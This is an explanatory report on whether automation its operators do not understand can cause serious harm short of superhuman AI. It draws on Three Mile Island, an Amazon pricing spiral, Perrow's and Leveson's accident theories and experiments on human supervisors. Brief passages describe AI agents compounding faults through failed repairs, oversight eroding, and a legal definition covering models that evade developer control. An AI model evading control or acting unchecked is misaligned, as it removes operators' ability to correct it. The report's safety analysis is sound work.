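# Can automation that its operators do not understand cause serious harm without superhuman AI?

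## The claim, and what it means not to understand a system

Companies, governments and armed forces run much of their work through chains of software in which one program acts on another's output. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, some are trading algorithms, and a growing number are AI agents. These agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, acting on their own between human checks. The people responsible for such a chain often cannot predict what it will do as a whole. Some engineers, accident researchers and AI researchers believe this ignorance is dangerous in itself, even if no program in the chain is more capable than a human expert.

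The weak form of the claim is that automation its operators do not understand causes large losses, such as a ruined firm, wrong decisions about thousands of people, or occasionally a death. The strong form is that it can cause a catastrophe. Evidence for the weak form is not enough to establish the strong one, because a long record of losses short of catastrophe could equally mean that people tend to catch these failures before they grow.

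A run of outages in the United States in November 2026, which hit air travel, banks and office software, shows how hard it is to separate the causes. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, attributes the outages to the side effects of increasingly powerful AI, but the causes it lists are more mixed. According to the government, the failure that grounded flights across the country began with the replacement of old copper wiring by fibre, when a network problem overwhelmed ageing equipment. That account does not involve AI. The column also cites banking executives and intelligence officials who attribute other outages partly to rushed security patches. AI tools had found weaknesses faster than people could investigate them, and the hurried repairs broke things. AI created the time pressure in those cases, but the failure was in how people handled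 their own systems.

### Terms

In this report, an operator is the person or team responsible for running an automated system and for stopping it when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act has a much broader definition, and *Article 3* also counts manufacturers, importers and distributors as operators. An automated pipeline is a chain of programs, models or agents in which each step acts on the output of others with little or no human work in between.

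The comprehension gap is the difference between what operators need to understand to predict, diagnose or stop a system's behaviour and what they do understand in the time available. For example, a team that needs a month with the logs to explain a fault has no gap if the fault takes a year to do damage, but a very large one if it takes an hour.

Other writers have named similar gaps. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe a "knowledge gap" between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. Their term applies to the technology in general, not to the particular people on shift. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes an "oversight gap" between the oversight a system needs and the oversight it gets. That gap can widen because people watch the system less or understand it less, or because the system comes to need more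 oversight than before and they don't adjust. A gap in comprehension can widen in the same two ways.

### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

A small but complete example comes from Amazon in 2011. A postdoc in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, and the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping. Eisen kept reloading the page until he found the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

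Let *p* be profnath's price at the start of a round. Bordeebook then asks 1.270589*p*, and profnath's next price is 0.9983 × 1.270589*p*, or about 1.268*p*. Each round therefore raises both prices by nearly 27 percent, so they double about every three rounds. Ten rounds at that rate take bordeebook's price from roughly $2.2 million on the day of the discovery to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the same two rules ran from there without intervention, bordeebook's price would pass its old peak in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

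Both rules were simple and made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and meant to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Each program did what its owner had set it to do. The problem was the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller had chosen. If the product is below 1, the prices fall towards zero; if it is exactly 1, they stay constant; if it is above 1, they grow without limit. Bordeebook's markup was not especially reckless, since any markup above 0.17 percent sends prices upward against an undercut of 0.9983. A smaller markup above that threshold would only have slowed the rise.

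This is an interaction failure, meaning harm that arises from how parts affect one another even though each part meets its specification. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case, although the two programs were barely AI, since each needed only one multiplication. "Harm" is also a strong word here, because Eisen mentions no buyer. The example shows how such failures happen, but it is not evidence of how bad they can get.

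### Predicting, seeing, stopping

Operators may fail to predict what a system will do, fail to see or diagnose what it is doing now, or not know how to stop it safely. A team may have any one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

When a system behaves differently from what its operator predicted, researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call it an "automation surprise." In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby proposed looking for such surprises in advance. An analyst describes the machine as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, describes the operator's mental model in the same way, and has a program search for sequences of events on which the two diverge. Each divergence shows where to change the design or the training. The method requires someone who can write down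 the whole system, which neither bookseller could have done because each knew only one of the two rules.

Even a single team building a single machine can fail to predict how it will behave. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting" in adaptive controllers, devices that continually re-estimate a model of the plant they control. When the plant ran steadily for a long time, the controller received too little varied input to keep its estimates accurate. The estimates drifted until the controller began to oscillate. The oscillation produced more varied data, so the estimates recovered and the oscillation stopped. Operators unfamiliar with the effect could not explain it. By their account, designers could not have foreseen it either, because it appeared only when the controller ran the real plant.

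Operators also need to see what a system is doing, which is separate from knowing how it works. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* attributes surprises to two main causes, poor mental models and poor information about the state of the automation, and argues that no single remedy will fix both. A pilot who knows every autopilot mode still can't tell what the autopilot will do if no display shows which mode is active, and more training won't help. The hardest case is a silent failure, in which a system produces wrong results for a long time while every indicator looks normal, as in the 2026 reports of "silent failure at scale" in business AI. The booksellers could have seen their problem, because their prices were on a public page, and a biologist worked out both pricing rules from the outside.

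A price list can be halted at any moment without hurting anyone, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight of high-risk systems, calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They should also be able to interrupt it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state", which takes much more than a stop button.

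Automated repair could make it harder to stop a system safely. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein considers a proposal to let AI agents respond first to software faults and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein worries that an agent could fail to detect that it is stuck and keep trying repairs that make matters worse. People would then face the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, plus the effects of every failed repair, and perhaps agents that are still making changes. This is a forecast, not a case report, but it does not require unusually capable agents.

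Whether a gap causes an accident also depends on whether people can step in on time. Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors that decide this: the delay between an output and its effect, how observable the system is, how much attention operators pay, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. The booksellers had a day between rounds, could see the prices, and could correct them with one edit, but they weren't paying attention. If each round had taken a thousandth of a second instead of a day, all 51 would have finished in about a twentieth of a second, too fast for anyone to step in, however closely they were watching.

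Some recent work argues that everyday use is widening the comprehension gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of overseeing AI agents are inadequate and can erode a person's ability to oversee at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that leading AI laboratories are moving away from human code review, and calls human approval of AI-written output meaningless if the approver does not understand it. If that is right, the gap can be wide even in a pipeline where people approve every step. Experiments on supervisors provide more direct evidence than these arguments about how much people's understanding decays.

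### What "short of superhuman" means

In this report, superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best human experts across most tasks. Being faster than people or better at one narrow job is not enough, since even a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic. The claim is that automation its operators do not understand can cause serious harm even if nothing in the pipeline has superhuman ability. Saying that such ability is a long way off would not defend this claim, because some AI already surpasses experts in certain fields.

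The answer depends on the threat model, or account of how harm would come about. In a comprehension-centred threat model, the danger comes from operators not understanding how systems interact. In a capability-centred one, it comes from what a sufficiently able AI system could do, either in pursuit of its own aims or if someone misuses it. The familiar arguments about AI escaping human control are capability-centred.

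The risk from operators not understanding a system can overlap with the risk from its capability. Hochstein expects more advanced agents to behave in more complex ways without becoming more human-like, which would make them harder to reason about. Greater capability would then matter because operators would understand the system less. This danger still differs from that of an AI system using its abilities against its operator, and treating the two as one makes it hard to identify what to fix.

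### How bad is bad

The word "catastrophe" needs a criterion, or the strong form of the claim can mean anything.

| Step | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Costly | Loss of money, time or convenience that those affected can make good, with no serious harm to anyone |
| Serious | A death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
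| Catastrophic | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident |
| Existential | Human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity cannot recover |

The criterion for "serious" follows the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The numbers for "catastrophic" come from California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models that passed in September 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a harm counts under the law only if a frontier model, meaning one trained with an extremely large amount of computing power, contributes to it in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault,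 extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

If a chain of mediocre programs interacted badly, poisoned a town's water and killed two hundred people, that definition would not cover the disaster. The AI Act takes a similar approach, since Article 3 ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Both laws adopt a capability-centred threat model. The scale keeps California's numbers but drops the condition that the model be very capable, because that condition would settle the question before any case was examined.

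A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property, which follows one of California's exclusions. Business lost during an outage does not count either. Otherwise an outage that lost a few airlines an afternoon's business could rank with a chemical explosion. These losses still count as serious if they are large enough to put a firm out of business or disrupt a country. Treating them this way makes the strong form of the claim harder to establish.

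Even so, the threshold for "catastrophic" is low enough that one airliner crash can meet it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets a higher threshold for an "AI disaster". In the wording that the trade association techUK reproduces, such a disaster disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Showing that automation can kill sixty people does not show that it can cause a disaster of that kind, and neither would show that it can cause extinction.

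### Three questions for every case

If one of the parts did not work as specified, the case may be an ordinary component failure, and the remedy is to test or replace that part. If all of them worked as specified, the cause lies in how they combined, which is the kind of cause that the sociologist Charles Perrow's accident theory emphasizes. The classification depends partly on where one draws the lines between part, system and surroundings, as Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge. It also depends on how good the specification was. The booksellers' programs met their specifications, but neither had what Eisen calls a "sanity check". A price ceiling would have ended the episode early, so the case was both an interaction failure and the result of sloppy work.

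Failing to understand a system is different from understanding it and ignoring the danger. A manager who reads an accurate warning and goes ahead anyway does not lack understanding. Money, deadlines or pride may explain that decision, and a clearer dashboard would not have changed it. The two cases are often hard to tell apart in practice, because an engineer elsewhere may know what the person at the controls does not, and because everything looks obvious after an accident. Nothing suggests that either bookseller knew about the spiral while it ran, although they could have worked it out in five minutes with a pencil if they had looked.

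One test of whether a harm depended on capability is whether a more or less capable system would have changed the outcome. If a cruder system would have done the same damage, the harm did not need capability. If only a very capable one could have done it, the case belongs to the capability-centred account. If a better system would have avoided the harm, the fault was too little ability. Operators complicate this test because they pay less attention as automation takes over more of the work, so a better system may fail less often but leave them less prepared when it does. The booksellers' programs had too little ability. They were probably about as simple as such programs can be, and one with even a very rough estimate of a biology book's value would have stopped within a few rounds.

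## Why accident theory expects operators to be surprised

The two booksellers could have found their error with simple arithmetic. Accident researchers argue that operators of some larger systems cannot do the same, because they don't understand the behaviour that causes the harm until it is too late. Charles Perrow based the best-known version of this argument on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979.

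According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began when the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The plant had no gauge for the water level above the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was filling up. A completely full pressurizer is itself a hazard, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

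In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures behind the accident, each of which the crew could easily have handled if it had happened on its own. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course page on Perrow's work, lists them: the pumps stopped, someone had left the valves on the emergency water lines closed, the relief valve stuck, and its indicator misled the crew. All four came within the first thirteen seconds. The indicator was a safety improvement. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant installed this signal light after the relief valve had failed once before. The light showed whether the valve had received a command to close, not whether it had closed.

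### Complexity, coupling and the word "normal"

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail now and then. Engineers add backups, so a single failure rarely does much harm. Occasionally, though, several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, which defeats the backups and confuses the operators. If the system also has no slack, the trouble spreads before they can work out what is happening. Perrow argues that a system that allows such combinations and has no slack will have an accident of this kind sooner or later. He calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common.

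The confusion comes from interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system can affect one another along paths that nobody planned, that people have forgotten, or that they cannot see. It has little to do with size or sophistication, and Perrow counts universities as complex. One of his examples is a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, passed through the seal around a shaft into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. The cargo and the engine were linked in this way only because they were close together, and no diagram of how the ship worked would have shown that link.

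Tight coupling is the lack of slack. In a tightly coupled system, the steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, only one method works, and the only backups are those the designers thought of in advance. *Book Review* adds that "fast" here means fast compared with human thinking. The same machine is therefore more tightly coupled for a slow or distracted crew than for an alert one.

Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes. Both properties vary by degree, so the boxes below are less precise than his chart.

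| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

A dam can fail disastrously, but its engineers will usually understand why. A university constantly produces surprises but has time to sort them out. Perrow expects trouble in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where surprises arise and there is no time to sort them out. These systems also place conflicting demands on management. Tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be quick and coordinated, but complexity requires local discretion, because only the people nearest the fault can make sense of it.

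### Why safeguards can make it worse

Perrow argues that adding alarms and backups, the obvious response to Three Mile Island, also adds parts that can fail and affect the rest of the system in their own ways. *Normal Accidents* cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed added complexity for failures that disable several components at once. Engineers had often added it to prevent such failures. On one of the Ranger moon probes, a short circuit in a safety device drained the power supply before the craft reached the moon. Dekker (2024) traces a related idea to Barry Turner, who argued in 1978 that the bureaucratic processes meant to prevent risk can help it grow unnoticed.

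New instructions can also cause problems. After Three Mile Island, the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, told plants to keep the emergency water running in similar conditions. According to Perrow, this proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company moved back towards its old advice.

None of this shows that safeguards do more harm than good. The NRC credits the reforms after 1979, which included better instruments and training, with making American reactors significantly safer. A safeguard adds the most risk when it shares power, signals or the crew's attention with the thing it protects. A thick concrete wall shares very little of these, while a second alarm panel competes with the first for the crew's attention. At Three Mile Island, so many alarms were sounding that the operators turned some off.

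### Counting the interactions

Perrow wrote in 1981 that the possible combinations of failures grow geometrically as plants get larger and more complex. A system of ten parts contains 45 pairs and 120 triples of parts. A system of fifty parts contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, which is about 27 times as many pairs and 163 times as many triples for five times as many parts. Testing each of the fifty parts on its own would leave all of these more than 20,000 combinations untested.

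Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of parts independently has one chance in a thousand of having a hidden harmful interaction. The ten-part system then has about a 4 percent chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-part system has about a 71 percent chance, even though the individual parts are no worse.

This argument counts every pair of parts, but most pairs in a well-designed system never interact. Suppose the engineers divide the fifty parts into five modules of ten that communicate only through fixed interfaces. Each module has 45 internal pairs, for a total of 225, and the modules form ten pairs among themselves. The total falls from 1,225 pairs to 235, and the chance of a hidden fault falls from 71 percent to about 21 percent. The number of triples falls proportionally further, from 19,600 to 610. Perrow concedes something similar in *Normal Accidents*, which describes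 complex interactions as few in number even in complex systems.

The count is therefore an upper limit, which engineers can lower a great deal. But they cannot easily prove that their modules are as separate as the drawings suggest. The tanker also had separate compartments, and two software modules with a clean interface may still share a server, a password store or a supplier.

### How speed can stand in for intelligence

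Coupling can also be put as a rough formula. If a fault does damage at a steady rate, then

loss = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act).

At Three Mile Island, alarms alerted the operators within seconds. Action was also quick once somebody thought of closing a backup valve. But diagnosis took more than two hours, during which about a third of the coolant escaped. Perrow reports that the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in designs from other firms. The same crew with the same misconception would have had more time at a plant with one of those other designs.

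If a clerk wrongly approves twenty payments of $100 an hour and the supervisor takes half an hour to notice and stop the error, the company loses $1,000. If a program makes the same mistake a thousand times a second, the company loses $180 million in that half hour. The program is no cleverer than the clerk, and the supervisor understands both equally well. The program does the damage before the supervisor responds, so it doesn't have to anticipate what the supervisor will do, as a highly capable adversary might.

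However, speed is easier to guard against than intelligence. A limit of $10,000 an hour on outgoing payments would hold the program's loss to $5,000 in that half hour, even if nobody found out what was wrong. A payment program also cannot look for a way around the limit. Where operators can safely halt a system without knowing what is wrong with it, the formula no longer includes the time to diagnose the fault. Reactors are dangerous in this respect because the core keeps producing heat after shutdown.

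The formula also covers silent failures. A fault that costs $1,000 a day is trivial if someone notices it within a few days, but it costs over a million dollars if nobody notices for three years. Where damage compounds, as it did with the booksellers' prices, each extra hour adds more damage than the one before.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Perrow's accidents begin with small failures, such as a stuck valve. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", as quoted in the engineering magazine Control. Such accidents are interaction failures in the strict sense.

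Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. Thrust reversers help slow a plane on the runway but would be very dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them unless its sensors indicated that the plane had landed. At Warsaw the plane hydroplaned, and this and other factors led the software to treat it as still airborne. The software worked as specified, but its designers had not specified what it should do on a runway like that one. A more reliable computer would still have blocked the reversers.

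*System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Leveson's conclusion in the book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is "a system property, not a component property". Leveson's method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. *System safety* (2018) explains that the aim shifts from preventing breakdowns to enforcing limits on how the whole system may behave. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, programs or regulators. They mark what each controller can command and what information it gets back, then look for ways the system could reach a dangerous state. For Three Mile Island, the drawing would show a command going to the relief valve and no information coming back about the valve's position.

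Perrow thinks a plant with a thousand or more valves will always have something like the misleading light somewhere, whereas Leveson sees the light as a design flaw that an analyst could have found in 1978. Leveson's view is more hopeful, but it depends on someone being able to diagram the system. A single manufacturer can do that for an aircraft, but it is much harder for an automated pipeline that crosses several companies, each of which keeps its own part private.

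In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how automation affects operators. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, such as taking over when something unforeseen goes wrong. Meanwhile, operators lose practice because the machine does the routine work, and they lose track of the system's current state because they are only watching. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the most investment in operator training.

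The argument is plausible but theoretical in this form, and the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments on people who supervise automation. The size matters because of the timing formula. If automation makes failures ten times rarer but triples the time people take to deal with each one, total losses fall by 70 percent, but each failure is three times as bad. A company could reasonably accept that trade-off for processing invoices but not for running a chemical plant.

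### Applying the theory to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart. They judged the systems of the time to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten, and it has, with the spread of AI agents that act on each other's output. Their best example of rising complexity is machine translation. Older systems worked in separate steps, with checks between them that could catch an error before it spread. A single neural network now does the whole job, so there are no separate steps to put checks between.

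They also cite the 175 billion adjustable numbers inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020. This is weaker evidence because complexity in Perrow's sense means unplanned interactions between parts, and a huge model doing one isolated task may have very few.

They add two properties to the chart, incompleteness and availability. Incompleteness means that AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fail on unfamiliar data. This is a real problem, but much of it is ordinary component failure. Availability is the more important addition, because almost anyone can run a model, while few organisations can build a reactor. Suppose an automated pipeline has one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident each year. A firm that runs it for forty years faces a risk of about 0.4 percent and can sensibly ignore it. Ten thousand firms running similar pipelines should expect about one accident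 a year among them. If they all rely on the same underlying model, their accidents may also happen around the same time.

One proposed remedy for a car that takes spoken orders is a confirmation screen. It loosens the coupling by making the system wait for an answer, but it helps only if the person answering understands the question.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply Leveson's approach instead. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) They argue that AI developers measure the safety of components and then treat the result as a measure of the whole system's safety. A company can learn something about a model from a benchmark, a content filter or a test for bias, but little about what happens when a hospital uses that model alongside its own staff, software and budget targets. This is a strong argument against safety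 claims that rest on model scores alone, however capable the model is.

Their other main claim is that people are wrong to think disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. In the cases they review, people often knew of the danger and the organisation failed to act, as when engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold. If that is typical, the usual problem is incentives, and making systems easier to understand will not solve it. That would weaken any threat model based on operators' lack of understanding.

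Three Mile Island supports both sides. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only about nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn other plants. The proposal stalled as it passed around the company, partly because some colleagues feared that the new advice would overfill the pressurizer, and the warning went out only after the meltdown. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, therefore had much of the knowledge that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

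Perrow answers that plants sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and that the ones that mattered can be identified only in hindsight. He adds that a memo helps only operators who already know which kind of accident they are in. Both points are fair, although this warning described the same mistake the crew later made. But *Unsafe at any AUC* starts from famous disasters and looks back for warnings, so it cannot show how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

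### Carriers, control towers and hindsight

High-reliability researchers, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick, studied organisations that rarely have accidents, such as the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where the work is complicated, fast and dangerous. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the traits Weick found in them, including constant training, redundancy, a culture of vigilance and decisions made close to the work. These traits also answer Perrow's dilemma about central control, because an organisation can centralise its goals and habits while leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

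Scott Sagan's study of the American nuclear arsenal favoured Perrow's theory over high-reliability theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Williams and Yampolskiy also report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that good organisations prevent accidents for a long time, but a clean record makes people complacent and practice slowly drifts away from procedure. When an unusual event then demands tight coordination, people can no longer provide it. They also point out that an "inevitable" accident matters little if it is due long after the plant has closed.

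The high-reliability cases show that complexity and speed do not always cause frequent accidents. It is less clear how far these cases apply to AI, because carrier crews rehearse the same operations repeatedly, whereas Kroll and colleagues describe a technology industry that values speed and novelty.

A more damaging criticism is that people decide which systems are "complex" and "tightly coupled" after seeing which ones fail. For example, when air traffic control turns out to be safe, Perrow can say that better rules and technology loosened its coupling. He may well be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can always reclassify the counterexamples.

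Chernobyl is an even better illustration, because writers sympathetic to Perrow disagree about what kind of accident it was. Bianchi and colleagues say the disaster unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. Kroll and colleagues describe it as an accident of interactions, in which investigators found no specific component failure. Princeton University Press' summary of *Normal Accidents* uses it to show how safety measures can backfire, because a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. But Perrow himself concluded that Chernobyl was not truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

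The best reply is to score systems for complexity and coupling in advance. Perrow cites a 1999 study in which Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker devised such measures for chemical plants, and he judges that it supported the theory. One study of one industry is a start, but it is weak support for a theory that people apply to everything from hospitals to language models.

### From surprise to catastrophe

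Perrow's own review of the record gives little support to the strong form of the claim. *Accidents, Normal* describes the system accidents in the book as causing deaths and damage but no catastrophe. It attributes the best-known disasters of the following years, including the gas leak that killed thousands at Bhopal in India, to avoidable mistakes. It also reports a US government estimate that 17 chemical releases in twenty years could have been as bad as Bhopal. None were, because a disaster on that scale requires the wrong wind, a crowd nearby, no warning and a poor emergency response, as well as surprised operators.

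The year 2000 date problem came closer to a large-scale test of automation. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that failures at the turn of the century would set each other off. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated. Perrow admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The test was imperfect, because governments and firms had spent years on repairs and people were watching for failures that night.

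Some of Perrow's forecasts have not come true. The encyclopedia entry said that growing air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents "on a monthly basis", and nothing like that happened. The 1981 article predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors within five years. That forecast is hard to check without a definition of "serious", but the article also predicted that the industry's catastrophic potential would begin to show after only five or ten years. More than four decades later, the NRC still lists Three Mile Island as the worst accident at an American commercial reactor.

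The theory is stronger when it predicts where accidents will happen and what will prevent them. Among similarly hazardous systems, those that independent judges rate in advance as complex and tightly coupled should have more accidents that baffle their operators. Adding slack, such as a delay or a spending limit, should reduce losses even if nobody understands the system any better. Replacing each component with a more reliable one should still leave some accidents. This last prediction is the easiest to check for AI because companies constantly replace the models in existing pipelines with newer ones. If newer models eliminated the baffling failures while the connections and speed stayed the same, Perrow and Leveson would be wrong about those pipelines, and bad components would have been the cause.

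## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Perrow and Leveson reason backwards from accidents, so they can be accused of hindsight. Experimenters avoid that problem because they choose the fault, know the right answer and can count how many people find it. The earliest relevant experiments used rules that a patient person could have worked through on paper, with no AI and almost no automation.

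### Small systems that people still get wrong

In 1989 John Sterman, who studies management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published results from a board game about beer. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every simulated week, each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive, so most players wait about four weeks for what they order. Each week, a case in storage costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game.

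Sterman analysed 11 teams, or 44 people, drawn from MIT students and business executives. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with about $204 for the best version of a simple ordering rule. Afterwards, many players blamed customer demand, which they imagined had swung up and down.

A short formula reproduced most of the players' orders:

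order = expected demand + *a* × (desired stock − stock in hand − *b* × beer on order)

Here *a* is how quickly the player tries to close a shortfall, and *b* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A careful player would set *b* at 1, but the average was 0.34. Suppose a player is 12 cases short, tries to close the whole gap every week, and deliveries take four weeks. With *b* at 1, the player orders 12 extra cases once. With *b* at one third, the extra orders over those four weeks are 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6, so about 29 cases arrive to fill a gap of 12.

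The players had placed those orders themselves, so they knew about them. Only the retailer could see what customers were buying. But in 2006 Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players in advance how demand would vary, and orders still swung more widely further up the chain.

In 1995, Ernst Diehl and Sterman ran an experiment without teammates. Each participant managed the stock of one simulated firm and knew its rules. The researchers varied how long decisions took to have an effect and how strongly those decisions fed back into later sales. Participants did well when the delay and feedback were small. As the delay and feedback grew, participants fell further short of what was achievable, and in the hardest versions many did worse than a rule that made no attempt to correct the stock.

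The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used much larger simulations. In the best-known one, 48 people each governed a fictional town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years, with almost unlimited powers. Some left it prosperous and others ruined it. The successful mayors asked more questions about causes and tested their guesses, while the unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one problem to the next. Lohhausen had about 2,000 variables, and participants learned about most of them only by asking, so the simulation tested how people explore a system as well as how they reason about it.

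These experiments show that a comprehension gap can arise without any AI. Capable adults who had every reason to do well failed to manage systems with only a few delays and feedback loops. But the participants were new to the task and had no tools. A spreadsheet with a column for beer on order would have corrected the most common mistake in Sterman's game, and real supply planners have such a spreadsheet.

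### Watching instead of doing

Unlike players in the beer game, who made every decision, people who supervise automation may make none until something goes wrong. They then face the out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of awareness and skill that Bainbridge predicted.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss of awareness in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, did a share of the work that ranged from none to all. Then it failed, and the participants had to continue without it. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Participants who had kept a part in the decisions lost less awareness, so Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to passivity.

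Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this type in 2014. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, but people performed worse when the automation failed. This harm was greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, which AI agents do all the time. The pooled result shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A company weighing rarer failures against slower recoveries would need to know whether recovery takes twice as long or ten times as long.

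People also tend to accept a machine's output and to assume that all is well when it gives no alert, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation. Those with an automated monitor missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while those without one missed 3 percent of the same events. Both groups had the same accurate gauges.

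### People checking the work of AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and wrong in four. In two of those four, the code failed the automatic checks. In the other two it passed them, making these small-scale examples of silent failure. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

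Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones, so a manager who asked participants how confident they were would have learned almost nothing about whether they had fixed the defect.

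Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain the result, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's bill, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants in 35 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those cases they looked at it without recognising what it meant.

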